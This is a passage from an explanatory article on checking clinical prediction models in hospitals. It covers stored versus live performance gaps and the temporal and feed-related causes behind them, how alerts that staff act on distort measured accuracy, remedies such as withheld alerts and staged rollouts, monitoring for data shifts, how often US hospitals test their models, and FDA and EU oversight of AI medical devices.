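If the warehouse records when each value became available, the team can separate hindsight from feed faults with one more run of the model. They remove values from the re-extracted data that weren't yet available at prediction time, then score the patients again. Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 on the re-extracted data, 0.77 after filtering and 0.75 live. Then 0.03 of the drop came from hindsight, which the stored-data test should never have counted, and 0.02 came from a fault in the feed that engineers can look for. Ötles and colleagues describe both kinds of cause but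 give one combined figure. The lost drug history was probably mostly repairable, since it came from admissions that were already over.

### Later studies

Teams that have since compared stored and live results have mostly reported the total gap without splitting it. Kamineni and colleagues, in the paper with the Michigan alert figures, tested the same approach at Massachusetts General Hospital, using a separately trained model with 799 inputs. Its AUROC was 0.744 on stored data from 2019 and 0.748 on live data from 2021. Perhaps neither the change in patients nor the live feed mattered. Or the 2021 patients may have been easier to predict, hiding a loss from the feed, as partly happened in Michigan. Nobody can tell which without re-extracting the 2021 data, so the gap is worth splitting even when the total is close to zero.

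*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software built at Stanford that runs research models inside the hospital's record system. The team used it to test 12 models that predict whether a routine blood test will come back abnormal. Over five weeks in early 2023, all 12 had a lower AUROC live than on stored data from 2015 to 2021. The losses ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged nearly 0.05. The 12 results are not independent, because the models used the same kinds of input and many of the same patients.

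Corbin and colleagues name three possible causes: a change in the data over time, entries that look available in the warehouse but aren't available live, and errors in matching warehouse fields to live ones. They didn't separate the effects of these causes. They found that the models were more accurate when more inputs were available, which suggests a problem with the live feed, although patients with fuller records may also be easier to predict. Extracting the same five weeks of data from the warehouse would have shown how much of the 0.05 loss came from the feed.

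The same software later ran the system in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025). When a doctor orders an expensive test for mutations in more than 200 genes linked to blood cancers, the model predicts whether the test will find a harmful mutation. The team trained it on 3,472 orders from 2018 to 2021 and ran it live from June 2022 to March 2023. Input distributions shifted despite careful mapping. During the study, an update to the record system also renamed drugs, and the laboratory added genes to the test, which changed the outcome the model was predicting.

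The AUROC was 0.76 on stored data and 0.77 live, and the team concludes that the model was robust to these changes. But the live interval runs from 0.66 to 0.87, and the study had planned for only about 100 live cases, too few to detect a loss as large as the average one in the 12 blood-test models. Drug names also mattered, because one of the most predictive inputs was a prescription for allopurinol, which doctors often give to people with leukemia or lymphoma. If an update renames that drug and nobody corrects the mapping, the input goes blank for every patient.

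A renamed drug is also hard to classify as either a temporal or an infrastructure shift. If the new name reaches both the warehouse and the live feed, the re-extracted data will contain the same fault and the loss will look temporal. If the warehouse translates it back to the old name, the loss will look like an infrastructure problem. It is therefore worth checking whether a software update caused a large temporal shift before concluding that the patients have changed.

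*Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, a London study, ruled out drift because its models had performed steadily throughout the test on stored data. That test covered eight months of 2023, so it can't rule out a change by the following spring.

Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, found faults in their system before launch. Their model predicts severe infection or the need for treatment in people newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a slow-growing blood cancer. For patients who appeared in both the research database and the Danish hospital record system, they ran the model on each version of the data and compared the risk level, confidence and ranked list of risk factors it returned. When any of these differed, they traced the difference from the risk factor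 to the variable behind it, then to the raw data, and corrected the table that translates names or units. They repeated this until every output matched.

Outputs matched on shared patients, but new patients still had missing data. Among patients diagnosed from 2018 onward, the hospital system had no usable value for disease stage in 72% and for an important genetic marker in 91%, compared with 0% and 21% in the research database. Doctors had recorded most of these facts, but in free text, and researchers had typed them into the research database by hand.

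Saved inputs can also be replayed through other models, as Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) did in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*. They ran models that predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in three German hospitals and logged every request. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.948 on stored data and 0.942 live, although at one hospital the delirium model lost 0.044 when predicting on the day of admission. When they replayed one hospital's logged requests through models trained at the other two, the average AUROC fell to 0.863. Replaying changes only the model, so a team can also use it to test a repaired or retrained version on the same inputs the old one received.

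### A sequence for a hospital team

Some apparent losses can be explained without re-extracting data. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, the UCLA study of deaths after surgery, the live AUROC was modestly but significantly lower than the original. The original model covered inpatients and outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so leaving them out makes the remaining patients harder to rank by risk.

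A change in the event rate can mislead in the same way. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports a model for predicting deaths in hospital whose AUROC was 0.87 on stored data and 0.86 live, while its AUPRC fell from 0.29 to 0.14. The share of patients who died had also fallen, from 3.0% to 1.6%. Even if the model ranked patients equally well, the lower death rate alone would reduce the AUPRC to around 0.18, so it accounts for most of the drop.

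A team can work through the possible causes in this order, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Recalculate the stored and live figures with the same code, using the same rules for who counts as a patient, what counts as an outcome and which scores to keep.
2. Compare the event rates. If they differ, estimate what the PPV and AUPRC would have been at the stored rate before looking for a fault.
3. Count the days on which the system failed and the patients it never scored. Calculate the live result with and without them.
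4. Wait about 30 days after the last discharge, or however long the hospital's records take to settle. Then extract the live period through the warehouse, using the live system's own list of patients, and run the frozen model.
5. Calculate the temporal and infrastructure shifts for the AUROC and for the number of alerts at the chosen threshold. Use the same resampled patients for the re-extracted and live data. If the warehouse keeps availability times, filter the re-extracted data and measure the hindsight separately.
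6. If the infrastructure shift is the larger, read the records of the 20 or so patients whose two scores differ most. Then swap the inputs group by group, starting with those that differ most often and carry the most weight. Repair the worst group and run the swap again.
7. If the temporal shift is the larger, compare results month by month and look for a date on which they changed, such as a software update, a new ward or a new laboratory test. If the model still ranks patients well but its scores have drifted, reset the threshold or recalibrate. Retrain it if the ranking itself has worsened.
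8. If both shifts are smaller than their uncertainty, leave the model alone and keep the silent run going until there are enough events to tell.
9. After any repair, test the new version on patients who played no part in finding the fault.

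## Validating again after clinicians start using the model

Once clinicians can see a model's alerts, patients' outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. A flagged patient who stays well counts as a false alarm in a silent trial, but after launch the same patient may have stayed well because a nurse read the alert and called a doctor.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 40.

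| Measure | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Measured PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns. The measured PPV halves because treatment kept 20 people well, and if it had saved all 40, PPV and sensitivity would both be zero. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this effect in a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, fewer patients develop low blood pressure, and the model then seems to overestimate risk.

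Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how acting on a model's alerts affects its measured performance. Using a published hospital model and its data, they assumed that staff treated some of the flagged patients who had gone untreated, and that this treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. AUROC and AUPRC fell further the more often staff acted and the better the treatment worked, though the model had not changed. In further simulations, where the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured PPV was about 65% too low and the sensitivity about 40% too low.

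Retraining on such data can undo the benefit. In the example, a new model trained on records from after the launch would estimate a 20% risk for the kind of patient the original model flagged. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new model stops flagging these patients, staff stop treating them, and their deterioration rate returns to 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyzes this problem.

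### Good accuracy can hide harm

A model can also harm patients while its accuracy holds steady or even improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best outlook, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it helps most.

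In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumors and 50 with fast-growing ones are alive at six months. Under the new policy, 70 and 30 are alive. Twenty more people have died, but the model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

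Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case, with one yes-or-no input and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. They also show that, in this case, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for decisions, because if it had changed treatment in a way that affected patients, outcome rates would have changed too. Real hospitals are more complicated, but there too a change in AUROC after launch can't be interpreted without knowing whom staff treated and what effect the treatment had.

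### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to withhold the alerts for a random sample of patients. The model still scores them, so the team can measure its accuracy on outcomes that the alerts did not affect. Comparing these patients with those whose alerts were shown also shows whether the alerts help. However, patients in the sample lose any benefit from the alerts. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding becomes harder to justify once staff rely on the alerts as part of normal care.

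The sample also has to be large. In the hospital with 27,000 admissions a year and a complication that affects 0.7% of them, withholding alerts for one admission in ten would give about 19 cases a year, so collecting 100 would take more than five years. Withholding them for half would give about 95 a year. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) offers two algorithms for choosing the size and recommends deciding before launch how the model will be updated. Staff also need to know which patients' alerts are being withheld, because a nurse who receives alerts for most of a ward may otherwise take the absence of an alert as a sign of low risk.

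Stepped introduction is easier to accept because everyone gets the alerts eventually. A hospital with 12 wards might switch on three each quarter, in random order. In any quarter before the last, it can compare wards that have alerts with wards that don't, and the model can keep running silently on the wards still waiting. But the comparison ends when the last ward goes live, so it can't show how the model performs two years later. Staff who move between wards also carry habits they learned from the alerts.

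A randomized trial with patient outcomes gives the strongest evidence of benefit, but *AI as an intervention* notes that such trials are expensive and that even adaptive designs may not keep pace with the technology. Ansari and colleagues explain why tracking deaths alone after launch gives weak evidence about the model. Deaths may fall because of the season or a new treatment, or fail to fall because staff ignore the alerts or have no effective treatment to give.

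An easier option is to choose an outcome that treatment can't change. For a model that detects cancer on a scan, that outcome can be a biopsy result. For a model that detects infection, it may be a blood culture taken before the first antibiotic, although an alert can prompt the culture. This option doesn't work for models that predict events that have not begun, such as a cardiac arrest tomorrow, because treatment could still prevent them.

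Adding treatment as an input to the model is usually not a simple correction. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may associate treatment with high risk and overestimate treated patients' risk even more.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the model as it is:

Corrected PPV = measured PPV − (change in the outcome rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged)

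In the example, the model cut the rate of deterioration from 5% to 3%, a reduction of 0.02, and flagged a tenth of patients. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 0.40, which is the true value. A hospital can't observe the reduction, so it has to estimate it from how many more patients staff treat and how well the treatment works. If the treated share rises from 5% to 15% and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, the estimated reduction is 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02. If the team assumed that treatment lowered risk by only 10 points, the corrected PPV would be 0.30.

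The correction recovered the true values in the team's simulations, but it needs an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully check for bias. It also assumes that staff respond only to alerts and that each patient gets a single prediction, so it doesn't apply to sepsis models that score a patient every 20 minutes.

### Repeated local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, a letter to *Nature Medicine*, that a model should be tested at every hospital before launch and again at regular intervals. In their view, a good result on one or two external datasets is weak evidence that a model will work at the next hospital. Many models also use inputs that depend on how a hospital works, such as when staff order tests. Youssef and colleagues write that if a readmission model worked equally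 well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. They suggest starting with the hospital's stored data, then running the model silently and tuning it on the data from that run.

The case for testing a model locally before launch is strong, and the varied results for Epic's sepsis model support it. Repeating the test after launch is harder, because using the model alters the outcomes the hospital measures. The letter does not address this problem, although it recommends retraining models over time, and altered outcomes do the most damage during retraining.

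A small hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would see about 21 cases of the complication that affects 0.7% of admissions. If the model's true sensitivity is 60%, a yearly check would have a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 81%, so the hospital would probably miss a real fall to 45%. About half of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The 71% of hospitals that belong to a larger system could pool their cases, though the result would be less specific to each hospital. An independent hospital can still count alerts and check that the inputs are arriving, which takes far fewer patients.

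In *Beyond One-Time Validation*, Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) suggest repeating validation on a fixed schedule, frequently at first, and also after a safety event, a change in equipment or procedures, or a shift detected by monitoring. Some of them work for a company that makes AI devices. Their procedure depends on getting confirmed outcomes with little manual work. They also point out that a hospital can stop using a device that performs poorly but can't retrain it, because only the manufacturer has the access and the regulatory standing to do so.

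Hellmeier and colleagues keep external validation as the starting point and require at least one outside test before a regulator certifies the device. This seems better than replacing external validation, because a hospital choosing between products needs evidence before it has installed any of them, and only a test elsewhere can provide that.

### Watching for shifts without waiting for outcomes

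Outcomes can take weeks to arrive, so some teams monitor the data instead. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts each day whether a patient on a general medical ward will die in the hospital within two weeks. A statistical test compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones and flags a shift if they differ by more than chance would explain.

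A method for detecting data shifts found one when a hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests it ran (blood tests used in diagnosing heart failure and clots). After those changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12. The method found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. It also found no shift across the covid-19 period as a whole, but a 14-day moving window detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. Updating the model whenever the method found a shift improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

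All of this was a simulation on stored records. When a value was missing and the patient had no earlier one, the team filled in a later one, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat high.

Monitoring a model's outputs after launch has an advantage, since preventing a death does not distort them. It can also miss the most important changes. If a new drug halves mortality but patients look the same on arrival, the model will predict the same risks as before, which are now twice as high as they should be. Monitoring can also raise false alarms. A daily test at the usual 5% level would falsely detect a shift on about 18 days a year even if nothing had changed.

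*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes many methods for detecting shifts, but only a few recent reports of monitoring in routine operation.

### How often hospitals test their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI built into their record systems. The table covers those hospitals.

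| Hospital tested for | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models had risen since 2023, when it was 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are probably too high. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and the respondent was typically the chief information officer, describing their own institution. Hospitals also decided for themselves what counted as a test, so a vendor's summary report and a six-month silent trial could both count. Eighteen percent of respondents didn't know whether anyone evaluated the models after launch.

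Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test for accuracy and bias. They were also less likely to use predictive AI. Among independent hospitals, 37% used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in a system. Richwine and colleagues report that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, counting tools outside the record system, and 77% used generative AI, but they give no figures on testing.

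### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, published a request for public comment titled *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*. It states that many AI devices are tested mainly on retrospective data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods can't predict how the devices will behave in a changing environment. The FDA asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use after launch, where the data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how users' behavior affects performance. The request was neither draft nor final guidance, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

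More consultation has followed. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after launch. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the paper's plan to rank devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In December, Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reported a contract for a system to track AI devices in use. None of these steps requires a hospital to retest a model on its own patients.

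In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data on a device while it is on the market. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, phases in additional duties for high-risk systems. Hellmeier and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither American nor European rules expressly forbid retraining a device at a hospital, but that both require validation comparable to the original. They found that the EU had not made clear which updates count as a "significant change", which determines whether a manufacturer can afford to retrain at each site.

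Reporting guidelines have no legal force, but journals use them. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should state how and when they measured each input, and how users should handle poor or unavailable input data. Under DECIDE-AI, which covers small early studies in which clinicians use the system, authors should report how the inputs were acquired, entered and processed, and what happened when they were missing or of low quality.

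An author could meet the TRIPOD+AI item on timing by giving only event times. Ramadan and colleagues propose a variable availability statement that would fill that gap. *AI as an intervention* calls for new guidelines on monitoring after launch.

### Few authorized devices have trials

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of them (2.5%). Twelve of the 34 had posted results, and three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

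The paper's abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective, which leaves 30 devices, or 2.2%. The search probably missed some evidence, though, because the team found trials through links in the FDA's summary pages, some of which they couldn't open, and did not look systematically for unregistered studies. The 2.5% is therefore the share of devices with a trial that an outsider can trace from FDA documents, and the share tested prospectively may be higher. The study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show whether AI devices are less likely to have been tested prospectively.

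Part of the explanation is legal. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may have had little clinical testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors reward authorization more than evidence of benefit, and that software may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

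One proposal is for a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorization, then a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. Whether 2,000 is enough depends on the outcome. A trial of that size would have at least the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deterioration from 20% to 15% of patients. Deaths are rarer, so a trial would need about 23,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 3.0% to 2.4%, and more if it assigned whole wards instead of individual patients. Few manufacturers could run a trial that large on one frozen version of their software, so the protocol would have to state which updates they may make during the trial.
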